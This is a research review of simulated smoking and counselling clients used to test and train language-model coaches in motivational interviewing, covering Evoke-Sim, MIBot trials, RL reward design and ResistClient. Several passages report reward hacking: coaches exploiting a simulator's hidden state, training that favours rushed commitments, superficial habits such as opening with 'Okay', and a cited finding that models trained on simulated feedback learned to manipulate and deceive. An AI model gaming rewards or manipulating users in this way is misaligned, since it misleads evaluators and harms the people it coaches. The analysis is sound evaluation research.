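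This is not quite the same as giving MI-Evoke the answers, because it has no access to the client's hidden motivations, and a coach for human smokers could use a classifier to calculate a similar score from what they say. But a human smoker doesn't become willing to plan at exactly 3 points. The 99% result shows that a coach can pass the test, and a client that nobody could persuade would be useless as a test. It doesn't show that MI-Evoke would do four times as well as MIBot with people.

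Evoke-Sim also favours questions over reflections. The classifier that identifies what the coach is asking for detects only questions, so a reflection never unlocks a new item from the profile. But MITI gives higher ratings to coaches who reflect more than they ask. MI-Evoke, the best performer, made only 0.63 reflections per question and MIBot made 0.90, both below even the "fair" ratio of 1:1. An expert who mostly reflected might elicit very little from this client.

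Another difficulty with the stages is that every client starts out unready to plan. The client model's background information includes the human smokers' ratings of confidence, importance and readiness, which determine how much sustain talk the client will tolerate before leaving. But the ratings don't change the conditions for discussing next steps.

An example profile in the appendix describes a smoker who tried to quit in the past week, considers quitting very important and is willing to start with one smoke-free break each day. Such a smoker might welcome an early question about what to try next, but Evoke-Sim would not answer it until the coach had drawn out both sides of the ambivalence and raised the change score to 3. The test therefore penalises some well-timed planning as well as premature planning.

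### MIBot with human smokers

MIBot's 23% is easier to check than the other results, because the 83 profiles come from people who had talked to MIBot. Ali and colleagues recruited them through Prolific and paid them to talk to MIBot and to complete surveys before the conversation, just after it and a week later. All smoked at least five cigarettes a day. From 159 people, they kept 106 who had little confidence that they could quit, or who were confident but did not consider quitting important. At the time, MIBot ran on GPT-4o, and the typical conversation lasted 19 minutes.

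| Rating from 0 to 10 | Before | Just after | A week later | Change after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in quitting | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 (p < 0.001) |
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 (p < 0.005) |
| Readiness to quit | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 (p = 0.22) |

About 60% of the smokers were more confident a week later, and 28% had not changed. Ali and colleagues chose confidence as their main measure because earlier research links it to successful quitting.

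The trial had no control group, and selecting people for low confidence makes some increase likely even without treatment. Some participants would have given their first rating on an unusually bad day, and their next rating would tend to be closer to their normal level. Paid participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want. The 1.7-point increase is therefore an upper estimate of any effect MIBot had.

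The smokers gave MIBot 42 out of 50 on an empathy questionnaire. Ali and colleagues compare this with an average of 46 for nurses in one study, while Ali's thesis compares it with an average of 40 across 64 studies of healthcare practitioners, so whether MIBot seemed more empathic than a human professional depends on the comparison. Its lowest mark was for making a plan of action with the smoker, as one would expect of a coach instructed not to rush.

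These ratings don't measure how many smokers committed to a change during the conversation, but the profiles give some indication. Zhu and colleagues kept a profile only if it included at least one next step that the smoker was willing to adopt or consider. If the model extracted the profiles correctly, all 83 of these smokers mentioned such a step while talking to MIBot, so at least 78% of the original 106 did. When Evoke-Sim played the same 83 smokers, MIBot drew out only 13% of their next steps and reached commitment in 23% of sessions.

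Considering a step is weaker than committing to one, which explains some of the gap. But this difference may be small in practice, because Evoke-Sim's commitment label includes even ideas for how the client could change. As the coach, GPT-5.2 may also follow MIBot's instructions differently than GPT-4o does, which could also explain the gap.

When Ali coded the 106 conversations, 36% of the human smokers' utterances favoured change, 13% opposed it and the rest were neutral. At those rates, ten utterances would give a change score of about 3.6 − 1.3 = 2.3. MIBot's sessions ended with an average score of 4.9 with profile-only clients and −0.9 with Evoke-Sim, so the smokers were close to midway between the two.

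This estimate is rough because Ali labelled each thought, whereas Evoke-Sim labels each reply as a whole. The 2.3 is also an average over entire conversations, while the simulated scores come from the end. The human smokers tended to voice sustain talk early and change talk later, so their final scores would probably have been above 2.3 and closer to those of the profile-only clients.

The amount of change talk also depends on the coding system. Ali and colleagues reported that 59% of the smokers' remarks for or against change favoured it. Ali later put the figure for the same conversations at 68%, using a newer model and a more detailed set of codes.

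These comparisons suggest that Evoke-Sim is too strict, at least as a stand-in for paid volunteers who have agreed to talk about smoking. They don't justify using the profile-only client, which committed too readily to a coach that bullied it. Smokers whose doctor or spouse had pushed them into a session might behave more like Evoke-Sim, but no data from such smokers are available to check this.

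Evoke-Sim also still invents facts far more often than the human smokers did. Zhu and colleagues had a model check every client turn for facts missing from the part of the profile that the client could see. With MIBot as the coach, it found invented facts in 7% of the human smokers' turns, 55% of the profile-only clients' turns and 47% of Evoke-Sim's. The human rate is low partly because the profiles came from those same conversations and so already contained most of what the smokers said. Even so, Evoke-Sim invents facts in nearly half its turns, so it may still portray a different smoker to each coach.

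The improvement also depended on the coach. Evoke-Sim reduced the rate of invented facts from 86% to 46% with MINA, but increased it from 29% to 41% with MI-Evoke. Part of the increase could come from how invented facts are counted, because Evoke-Sim hides most of the profile at first and a client that correctly guesses a hidden fact still counts as inventing it.

MIBot v6.3B, the other version of the chatbot in Ali's thesis, resembles MI-Evoke in that it chooses a technique before writing each reply, but it has no access to a simulator's stages or change score. Ali tested it with 93 human smokers. Their confidence rose by 1.7 points after a week, the same as with v6.3A, and 73% became more confident, compared with 61% for v6.3A. But the importance they attached to quitting did not change, and they gave the chatbot only 36 out of 50 for empathy.

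Ali did not assign smokers to the two versions at random, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, none of the differences is close to the gap between 23% and 99%. If choosing a technique first explained most of MI-Evoke's advantage, v6.3B should have done clearly better with people than v6.3A. More of the advantage probably came from MI-Evoke's ability to read the simulator's record.

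## What a coach learns when trained against a compliant client

Zhu and colleagues changed their coaches' instructions but didn't train the coaches. Training alters the model itself, so a habit that earns reward with simulated clients persists when the coach talks to real people. If simulated smokers accept a quit date from anyone, a coach might learn to propose one in its first reply.

### How a simulated session becomes a training signal

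Each round of training starts partway through a conversation, for example just after a simulated smoker has said that cigarettes are the only break they get. The coach model writes several possible replies. The simulated client answers each one, and each version of the conversation may continue for a few more turns. A judge scores the versions, and training makes the coach more likely to give the replies that led to higher scores.

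Developers often use one of two methods for this last step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of replies to the same remark and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes a whole group of replies and, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, calculates an advantage for each:

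advantage = the reply's reward − the group's average reward

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and replies with a negative one less likely. If a group of four replies receives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, so the first three have an advantage of 0.25 and the fourth has −0.75. If all four receive 1, every advantage is zero and the coach learns nothing from them. A client that accepts whatever the coach proposes would produce many groups like this.

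### A toy model of early requests

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A coach can ask for a commitment at once or after three turns of evoking. The session ends with that request, and the coach receives a reward of 1 if the client accepts and 0 otherwise. A compliant client accepts with probability 0.9 whenever the coach asks. An ambivalent client accepts with probability 0.1 if asked at once and 0.9 if asked after three evoking turns.

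Training may also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, a commitment after three turns is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the average reward for evoking first is 0.729 × 0.9 = 0.656.

| Client | Discount per turn | Ask at once | Evoke, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Compliant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.656 |
| Ambivalent | None | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ambivalent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.656 |

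Without a discount, training against the compliant client favours neither choice, so the coach would mostly keep the habits it started with. With the discount, training favours asking for a commitment at once. A coach that learned to do this would get a commitment from 10% of ambivalent clients, compared with 90% if it evoked first.

Adding some ambivalent clients to the training set may not be enough. If the coach can't tell ambivalent clients from compliant ones, and a share *p* of clients is compliant, asking at once has an expected discounted reward of 0.1 + 0.8*p*, while evoking first has one of 0.656 regardless of *p*. Asking at once has the higher reward when *p* is above 0.695, so the coach would still learn to do it even if 30% of clients were ambivalent.

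The result depends on rewarding the commitment regardless of how the coach got it. If a judge deducted more than 0.244 for a premature request, evoking would yield a higher reward even with the compliant client. The result also depends on the discount, or on some other reward for brevity.

Training can favour rushing even when the client responds somewhat to the coach's behaviour. With the discount, rushing earns more reward on average if the client accepts an immediate request more than 65.6% of the time, even if evoking would raise acceptance to 90%. Zhu and colleagues' profile-only clients were well above this threshold, since 89% of them committed even to the confrontational coach.

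The same sessions also cast doubt on the assumption that evoking takes longer. With profile-only clients, MI-Evoke needed fewer turns than the confrontational coach, so a discount would have favoured MI-Evoke. But the confrontational coach argued at length, and a coach that politely asked for a quit date in its first reply might have finished sooner than either.

The rule that one request ends the session matters too. If an ambivalent client could refuse an early request and carry on as if nothing had happened, then without a discount, asking at once, then evoking and asking again would succeed with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, slightly better than the 0.9 from evoking first. Even with an ambivalent client, the coach learns to wait only if asking early carries a penalty, such as losing the client's trust. Simulated clients usually don't track lost trust.

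### Training on satisfaction and alliance

In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) trained an MI coach with look-ahead simulations. At each turn the coach, a Llama-2-7B model, wrote several replies. The simulation then continued the conversation from each reply for up to five remarks, three from the client and two from the coach. A judge scored every branch, and the best and worst replies became a training pair if their scores differed by at least 0.1. The conversation continued from the best reply. The researchers ran seven rounds of this with DPO and tested the coach in 96 conversations after each round.

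OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played both the client and the judge. The client's profile gave age, gender, problem (smoking or obesity), how long the problem had lasted, earlier attempts to solve it and level of cooperation. Baruch and colleagues don't describe how an uncooperative client should react to premature advice, and they don't report results by level of cooperation.

The reward was the average of two questionnaire scores, one from five questions about satisfaction with the session and the other from 17 about the therapist's manner and relationship with the client. "Did you learn anything?" and a question on how relevant the learning was to everyday life together make up 20% of the reward, and a coach could raise both scores by giving advice. Another item gives a higher score if the therapist "took charge of the conversation", but it counts for only 3%. Other items favour MI, such as whether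 the therapist seemed to understand the client and treated them as an equal. No item measures whether the coach gave advice without permission or pressed for a plan too soon.

The average score rose from 3.45 before training to 3.98 after seven rounds with look-ahead. Conversations shortened from 43.7 turns to 34.4. Baruch and colleagues interpret this as greater focus, and the coach may have wasted fewer turns. But a coach that had learned to start planning early could also produce shorter sessions and satisfied simulated clients. Nobody measured prescribing before or after training, so the results fit either explanation.

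The client's reactions probably account for less than half of the improvement. In a version without look-ahead, the judge scored each reply before the client answered, and the best coach still reached 3.78. The further gain from look-ahead was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the improvement on the relationship questionnaire was. GPT-3.5's scoring of the coach's words may therefore have shaped the coach more than the client's compliance did.

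Five remarks is also a short look-ahead for MI. In the toy model, the simulation would stop after the third evoking turn, just before the request that makes evoking worthwhile. A judge could still reward good evoking for its own sake, but it would not see the commitment.

The same judge also scored the final tests, and Baruch and colleagues report only a moderate correlation between its scores and human assessments.

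### Training on a coach's reasoning

Reinforcement learning can be done without a simulated client. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a coach's private reasoning, including what the client believes and wants, how much the client trusts the coach, and which MI technique to use next. A larger model reads this reasoning and writes the reply.

The training data came from the good sessions in AnnoMI. For each thing the human counsellor said, GPT-4o generated reasoning that could have led to it. The small model first learned to imitate this reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it then received up to one point each for using the required format, matching GPT-4o's reasoning, and being rated reasonable by a separate reward model.

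The client's words in each recording were already fixed, so the coach couldn't gain anything from a simulated client's willingness to agree. The reward also didn't directly penalise prescribing. The list of techniques includes advice and help with setting goals, and the model earned credit for choosing them where the human counsellor had. The choice of technique contributed at most a sixth of a point out of three.

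Simulated clients appeared only in the tests, where GPT-4o played them using the team's earlier simulation framework. A classifier then calculated the share of the coach's replies that were consistent with MI.

| Model writing the replies | Basic prompt, no MIThinker | MIThinker after imitation | MIThinker after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 57.2% | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 93.1% | 94.7% |

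Yang and colleagues reported the share, an indirect measure of prescribing, before and after reinforcement learning. It rose by about 1.5 percentage points, a change that is hard to interpret because the classifier's accuracy was only a little above 70%. Still, the coach showed no sign of drifting towards prescribing. Preference training on recorded sustain talk is another way to train a coach without a live simulated client.

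### A health coach trained against a fixed client

No published experiment appears to have trained an MI coach against a compliant client and counted its prescribing before and after. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*. They trained one coach against a client that stayed the same and another against a client that was learning at the same time to make remarks that lowered the coach's scores.

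Both clients began as the same model, which had been trained on dialogues between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. Each client's profile listed at least three goals and three challenges. When the initial client talked to the initial coach, the judge classed 80% of its remarks as ambivalent, 4.5% as clearly in favour of change and none as resistant. The client rarely pushed back, though it was not compliant in the toy model's sense.

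The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled each sentence of the coach's reply, with eight labels for behaviour that goes against MI, including premature planning, unsolicited advice and arguing for change. It then scored the reply from 1 to 5 on three of MITI's global measures: cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk and empathy. It did not score partnership, the measure that most directly penalises a coach for imposing goals.

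The reward for a reply included discounted scores from later turns. Unlike the toy model's discount, this one does not encourage rushing. Each further reply by the coach adds at least one point before discounting, so ending a session early would lose reward.

The final test used a difficult client, taken from the eighth round of the joint training.

| Coach | Sentences that go against MI | Average of the three scores |
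|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0% | 2.57 |
| After 12 rounds with the fixed client | 1–2% | 3.10 |
| After 12 rounds with the changing client | 0.4% | 4.25 |

Training against the fixed client greatly reduced behaviour that goes against motivational interviewing. This counts against a simple version of the drift claim, in which any undemanding client makes a coach prescribe more. The judge scored the coach's sentences, and unsolicited advice lowered the score regardless of how the client responded.

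The fixed client did not keep the coach improving. The coach's average score was 2.97 after five rounds and changed little afterwards. Long and colleagues explain that once the coach had stopped making obvious mistakes, all its possible replies got similar scores and the judge had little basis for preferring one. The undiscounted toy model has the same problem, because the coach earns 0.9 whatever it does.

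The gap between 3.10 and 4.25 probably overstates the benefit of training with the changing client. The test client came from the training of the coach that had practised with the changing client, so the other coach had not practised with clients like it. The test client was also emotional in most of its remarks, and the scoring rules cap the mark for cultivating change talk at 2 if a coach tries to evoke it while the client is upset. The other coach may have lost marks for evoking at the wrong moment rather than for prescribing.

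The same judge supplied the training signal and the final scores. One trained MI practitioner compared 80 pairs of the judge's preferred and rejected replies and agreed with the judge on 62. Agreement was 90% in the third round, 65% in the ninth and 75% in the twelfth, which is consistent with the replies becoming harder to tell apart.

Long and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 as a coach, with a prompt but no extra training. With a client told to be resistant, 28% of its sentences went against MI. Its average across the four test clients implies a rate of under 1% with a client told to be ambivalent. A coach trained only with the ambivalent client would seldom argue or advise, so a judge would have few chances to discourage this behavior. We don't know whether training against the fixed client would have prevented it with resistant clients, because the coach trained that way was tested with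 only one client.

### Evidence from other tasks

The claim that training against a compliant client teaches a coach to stop using motivational interviewing therefore rests on the toy model and on results from other tasks. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of a small general-purpose assistant with GRPO, varying only the simulated user. Two judge models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward.

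The simplest simulated user was a language model prompted to role-play, with instructions to be vague at first, save effort and occasionally make mistakes. A second version opened with a real person's first message, and a third also had a personality trait, such as impatience. The last simulator was the same model after further training on the human messages in a large public collection of chatbot conversations.

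Then 283 people worked with the assistants on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with simplest role-play user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with user model built from human data vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
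| Trained with user model built from human data vs trained with simplest role-play user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the role-play user brought no detectable benefit to people, although it raised the assistant's score with that same simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-play user, at 88.5 and 88.7, but their scores were 72.9 and 82.5 with the user model built from human data. A developer who trained and tested with the role-play user would have missed that the training did not detectably help people and that the alternative was better.

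More elaborate role-play helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with the simplest role-play user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. This rose to 61.3% when the role-play included real opening messages and personalities, and to 68.4% with a user model built from human data. Using a larger user model brought a significant gain only when that model was trained on human data. A possible reason comes from *Beyond Compliance*, which traces simulated clients' over-compliance to the data from which models first learn language. If that is right, a larger role-play model could be more fluent but just as agreeable.

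The user model built from human data helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing, and did not help in mathematics or programming. MI is also open-ended, so the choice of client might also matter when training a coach. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, the assistant trained with role-play fell further behind as conversations got longer, which would matter in a 45-minute session.

The comparison with coaching has limits. People who want help with a blog post usually welcome suggestions, so their choices could reward the behaviour that MI is meant to restrain. Also, the assistant trained with the role-play user did neither better nor worse with people than the untrained one, whereas the drift claim is that a coach gets worse.

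Some other studies do report harm from training. Suh and colleagues cite work by Williams and colleagues in which language models trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate and deceive. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model to write replies that psychologists would prefer, as predicted by a reward model built from psychologists' judgements. The predicted preference kept rising during training, but the model's score on a separate benchmark of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39.

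The counselling model learned superficial habits that the reward model scored highly. By the end of training, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Training it in longer conversations with a simulated user didn't prevent the problem. Baldo and colleagues did not measure prescribing, and they attribute the problem to a flaw in the reward, which could distort an MI coach's training even if its simulated clients were realistic.

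## Building simulated clients that resist

Researchers have tried to make simulated clients less compliant by controlling them with software or by training the underlying model. With software control, an ordinary language model still writes the client's replies, but separate rules determine how ready the client is to change and what it may say, as in Evoke-Sim's staged disclosure. Training instead changes how the model itself responds, using examples of resistance.

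### A client that moves through stages of change

Yang and colleagues designed a simulated client specifically for MI that later projects have used as a baseline. They chose 86 clients from the good sessions in AnnoMI and had GPT-4 write a profile of each from the transcript. A profile lists the behaviour in question, personal details, a motivation that could lead the client to consider changing, beliefs that stand in the way, plans the client might accept, and a receptivity score from 1 (low) to 5 (high). One profile describes a teenager who has drunk beer once or twice and thinks this is normal because his friends drink too. Only the effect of alcohol on his soccer might change his mind.

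The client passes through three stages. In precontemplation it sees no need to change, in contemplation it sees the need but hesitates, and in preparation it is ready to make plans. After each remark by the coach, the software takes four steps:

1. It checks whether the client changes stage. The client enters contemplation once the coach mentions the motivation in its profile, and preparation once the coach has dealt with the beliefs holding it back. The session ends after they have discussed a plan the client accepts.
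2. It picks an action from those the stage allows. In precontemplation, for example, the client can deny the problem, downplay it, blame something else, share information or make polite conversation. A language model estimates how likely each action is at this point in the conversation. The software averages these estimates with the frequencies among AnnoMI clients at the same stage and receptivity, then draws an action at random.
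3. If the action calls for personal information, it selects one item from the profile.
4. The language model writes a reply that fits the stage, the action and the selected item.

Yang and colleagues compared this client with simpler ones and with the AnnoMI recordings. GPT-3.5 played the coach and the simulated clients. Experts rated the realism of six of the clients from 1 to 5.

| Client | Average receptivity | Motivated by turn 20 | Average turns until motivated | Realism |
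|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | 4.12 | 96% | 9.8 | 2.38 |
| Profile and list of actions in the prompt | 3.86 | 94% | 9.9 | 2.50 |
| Consistent MI client | 3.32 | 69% | 18.6 | 3.16 |
| AnnoMI recordings | 3.27 | 48% | 27.6 | 4.72 |

The software closed about half the gap in how quickly clients became motivated. A stronger model alone closed much less of it. When GPT-4o played the client with only a profile in the prompt, 90% of clients had become motivated by turn 20.

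The software also made receptivity adjustable. Yang and colleagues set it to 1, 3 and 5, and experts who read the sessions rated the client's receptivity at 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3. The client given only a profile and a list of actions was rated 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0 at the same settings, so the prompt's description of an unreceptive person had almost no effect.

The comparison with recordings is weaker evidence of realism than it looks. The AnnoMI clients are actors in demonstration videos, and human coaches conducted those sessions, so the recorded and simulated sessions differed in coach as well as client. The four expert raters also co-wrote the paper. Yang and colleagues report that the simulated client's mix of actions closely matches the recordings, but the software had copied its action frequencies from those recordings.

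The rule for leaving precontemplation is a more serious problem for MI. The coach has to name the client's hidden reason for changing, whereas in MI the coach asks and the client supplies the reason. In one of the paper's examples, the coach twice asks the teenager what benefits he might see in drinking less, but he denies that anything needs to change and the coach gives up. In another, the coach asks whether he has noticed any effect on his training after a night of drinking, and he begins to reconsider at once.

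Yang and colleagues also tried a version in which the client could slip back a stage. Persuading the client can work just as well as drawing out his own reasons for change. In their example, the coach tells a drinker that cutting down could improve his endurance and energy, and he answers, "You make a really good point." MITI penalises coaches who supply the reasons themselves, but with this client a coach could run through health, money, family and sport until one matched the profile. The client resists more than a compliant one, but it may still reward prescribing.

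### Training a client on rewritten sessions

*Beyond Compliance* describes ResistClient, a small language model (Qwen3-8B) trained to simulate resistant clients. The researchers started with 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions on depression, relationships, stress at work or school, and personal growth. They interviewed counsellors about what provokes resistance and made a table of triggers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then wrote a profile of each client and searched the session for a remark likely to provoke that client. Where it found one, it rewrote the client's reply as resistance and adjusted the next few turns to fit. This produced 1,761 sessions containing resistance.

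| Type of resistance | What the client does | Typical trigger | Number in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Gives vague, politely cooperative answers | Open or reflective prompts to explore more deeply | 1,277 |
| Defensive | Questions the coach's competence or methods | Discussion of the coach's methods or intentions | 975 |
| Emotional | Shows anger, sadness or despair | Prompts that stir up strong feelings without enough reassurance | 624 |
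| Avoidant | Changes the subject or evades the question | Questions about core conflicts or personal responsibility | 363 |
| Controlling | Clings to its own view and rejects guidance | Direct advice, reframing or setting the agenda | 116 |

"Compliant resistance" means agreeing on the surface while giving the coach nothing to work with, as when a drinker answers "fine, whatever you say". It is different from the behaviour of a compliant client.

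Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate the rewritten sessions. Given a profile and the conversation so far, it had to produce a type of reaction, a reply and the reason behind it.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the client's reasoning. Before each reply, the model writes down how the profile might make the client resist, how the coach's latest remark would affect the client, and which reaction should follow. The researchers ran conversations based on 300 profiles and generated three versions of every client turn. Four professional counsellors scored each reasoning step, the reply, and whether the reply matched the chosen reaction. GRPO then made the higher-scoring versions more likely. The matching score counts towards both the choice of reaction and the reply, so the model loses reward on both if it chooses a defensive reaction but writes a reply that politely agrees.

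In a sample session, the client is an overworked perfectionist. When the coach suggests asking others for help, she replies that she grew up being told to be strong, so the coach may not understand her situation. She becomes distressed when the coach tries to redefine strength, and opens up after the coach acknowledges how responsibly she has handled the pressure. Her reactions to advice and affirmation are much as motivational interviewing would predict.

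### Why the timing of resistance matters

To test the timing of resistance, the researchers replayed 100 of the rewritten sessions with the coach's words fixed and had different models play the client. Precision is the share of a model's resistant replies that came at turns where the client in the rewritten session also resisted. Recall is the share of resistant client turns in the rewritten sessions where the model also resisted.

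The published figures can also be used to calculate how often each model resisted when it should have cooperated. ResistClient resisted in 38.0% of turns with a precision of 70.4%, so 26.8% of all turns were correct resistance. Its recall was 79.0%, so resistance was called for in 26.8 / 0.790 = 33.9% of turns. The client should have cooperated in the remaining 66.1%, but ResistClient resisted in about 17% of those turns.

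| Model playing the client | Precision | Recall | Resisted when it should have cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 36.5% | 48.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 52.9% | 57.6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 59.3% | 62.9% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 63.5% | 73.9% | 22% |
| ResistClient | 70.4% | 79.0% | 17% |

A client that resists at random penalizes good coaching as often as bad. The prompted Qwen3-8B was close to random, resisting in 49% of the turns that called for resistance and 43% of those that did not. A coach who avoided every trigger would therefore have met only slightly less resistance than one who set off a trigger with every remark. Training a coach against such a client would add noise to its reward and teach it little. ResistClient resisted in 79% and 17% of those turns, respectively, so a coach could learn far more from it.

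These results depend on whether the rewritten sessions show resistance when people would actually resist. DeepSeek-V3.2 determined when that was, and the counsellors' labels matched its own reasonably well (kappa 0.72). ResistClient was trained on sessions rewritten in the same way, which gave it an advantage over the prompted models. *Beyond Compliance* doesn't say whether the researchers kept the 100 test sessions out of the training data.

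In the data, the most common type of resistance follows open or reflective prompts, which are MI's main tools for evoking, and the rarest type follows direct advice. A client whose timing matches the data exactly could therefore still discourage a coach from evoking. The counts don't prove that it would, because the coaches in the original sessions may have given little advice. Researchers could check by applying MITI's behaviour codes to the coach's remarks and comparing how often ResistClient resists after each kind.

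*Beyond Compliance* interprets the small number of controlling reactions as a sign of realism, since Chinese clients seldom confront a counsellor openly. But a language model inserted these reactions, so their frequency is weak evidence of how Chinese clients behave.

### Cooperation, realism and the performance of coaches

The researchers also compared ResistClient with three other simulated clients in complete sessions. Patient-Psi has a profile based on cognitive behavioural therapy and no special mechanism for resistance. AnnaAgent is prompted to be reluctant, and its software assigns it a random emotional state at each turn. Yang and colleagues' client was run with receptivity set between 1 and 3. All four clients talked to the same coach, SoulChat2.0, a language model trained for counselling. Professional counsellors also talked to each client and rated its realism from 0 to 3.

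| Simulated client | Cooperative replies | Average turns | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Psi | 87.9% | 11.2 | 1.87 |
| AnnaAgent | 78.6% | 12.7 | 1.95 |
| Consistent MI client | 62.3% | 16.7 | 2.01 |
| ResistClient | 60.8% | 17.9 | 2.39 |

Lower cooperation alone did little to make simulated clients more realistic. Cooperation was more than 25 points lower for the consistent MI client than for Patient-Psi, but realism was only 0.14 higher. ResistClient cooperated about as often as the consistent MI client but seemed more realistic, perhaps because its resistance was more varied and better timed. The paper describes the consistent MI client as repeating similar signs of low receptivity.

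The raters were the same four counsellors who had checked the labels and scored ResistClient's training replies, so they were not independent. They did not rate a human client in this comparison, so it's unclear how far 2.39 is from what a human client would have scored. The consistent MI client's cooperation rate partly reflects the receptivity range the researchers chose.

Eight language models then coached ResistClient across 100 of its profiles. Four are specialised for psychological support (MeChat, MindChat, Psyche-R1 and SoulChat2.0), and four are general-purpose. The counsellors rated each coach from 0 to 3 on progress after resistance and on drift. The paper uses "drift" to mean repetitive replies, repeated questioning and failure to address the client's concerns, rather than a move from evoking to prescribing.

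| Coach | Client turns with resistance | "Drift" (lower is better) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche-R1 | 38.3% | 1.48 | 1.98 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 39.2% | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4% | 1.67 | 2.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 1.58 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.8% | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| GLM-4.6 | 44.5% | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| MindChat | 48.8% | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| MeChat | 51.9% | 2.08 | 1.68 |

Coaches that met more resistance generally received worse ratings, although the raters could see the resistance in the transcripts and may have judged the coaches partly by it. Specialised training doesn't explain the ranking, since specialised models took the top two and bottom two places. SoulChat2.0 had an unusual advantage because it had been the coach in the conversations used for ResistClient's reinforcement learning.

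Even the best coaches met resistance in more than a third of turns, so ResistClient may resist fairly often whatever the coach does. Seven of the eight coaches were never tested with an easier client, so the experiment can't show whether a compliant client would have ranked them differently. Nobody counted how often the coaches prescribed.

### How much resistance is normal

*Beyond Compliance* treats a lower cooperation rate as a sign of a more challenging client, but no one has established what rate is realistic for a client. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) provide a rough point of comparison in *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*. They ran a free text-based counselling service in China and labelled 520 randomly chosen sessions between experienced counsellors and people seeking help.

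Of 26,134 client reactions, 84.7% were positive, 2.9% were negative and 12.4% were neither. Negative reactions included defending one's own view, expressing confusion and changing the subject. By this measure, Patient-Psi's 87.9% cooperation looks more typical than ResistClient's 60.8%.

The categories don't match exactly. Li and colleagues count brief confirmations as positive, but some of these might be compliant resistance under ResistClient's categories. Even if every confirmation and every unclassified remark concealed resistance, though, resistance would make up only about 30% of reactions. *Beyond Compliance* argues that published counselling data contain too little resistance because researchers remove difficult material to protect privacy. That explanation fits the service's own sessions less well, because they were chosen at random.

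These clients had sought help, however, and their counsellors made about four times as many supportive remarks as challenging ones. Reluctant clients, or any client facing a coach who lectures, might resist much more. A simulator therefore needs to reproduce how often particular kinds of people resist after particular kinds of remark, rather than aim for a single overall rate.

Automatic detection could make such rates easier to measure. *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) uses a tool called RECAP to find resistance in Chinese text counselling, with a reported accuracy of 91.4%. That is good enough for collecting examples but poor for measuring how often something rare occurs. If 3% of remarks were resistant and RECAP were right 91.4% of the time on both kinds of remark, it would flag about 11% of them, and three quarters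 of those flags would be wrong.

### Theories and rules built into the client

If designers use MI theory to decide when a simulated client opens up, coaches that follow the theory will succeed by design, so their success can't confirm the theory. This is a problem when researchers treat the client's progress as evidence that the coach would help people, but not when they only want to check whether the coach follows MI.

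Basing simulated clients on recordings reduces the circularity only if the recordings are independent of the theory. Yang and colleagues took their action frequencies from videos made to demonstrate MI, in which good coaching is supposed to succeed. ResistClient draws on a general theory of resistance in counselling, but its developers still used a language model to decide where clients should resist. The ABAB experiments by Patterson and Forgatch better support one rule, that teaching and confronting should increase resistance, because they tested it on people.

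Some newer designs model the client's reaction to the coach more explicitly. In *PatientAct*, what the client discloses depends on its trust in the therapist. In *CALM-IT* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an MI client appraises each of the coach's remarks, then updates its rapport, emotions, readiness to change and immediate goal. Rapport can build slowly, and in one example it reaches 0.78 after more than 40 turns. The rapport score gives the client a lasting record of trust, which simpler clients lack, but that record still depends on a language model's assessment of which remarks deserve trust.

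Nguyen and colleagues compared their system with Yang and colleagues' client paired with their coach, CAMI. A model judge gave the new system's dialogues an average of 4.45 for effectiveness, and the reported improvement implies a score of about 1.2 for the pairing. However, the two systems used different clients as well as different coaches, and a client that changes its mind more readily can make a dialogue look more effective. The study's consistency measures are more useful for judging realism because they penalise agreement that is higher or lower than in AnnoMI.

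*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) criticises ResistClient for limited interaction between client and coach, and proposes a client whose resistance comes from its beliefs and changes with what the coach does. The criticism seems somewhat overstated, since ResistClient's perfectionist client resisted advice and softened after affirmation.

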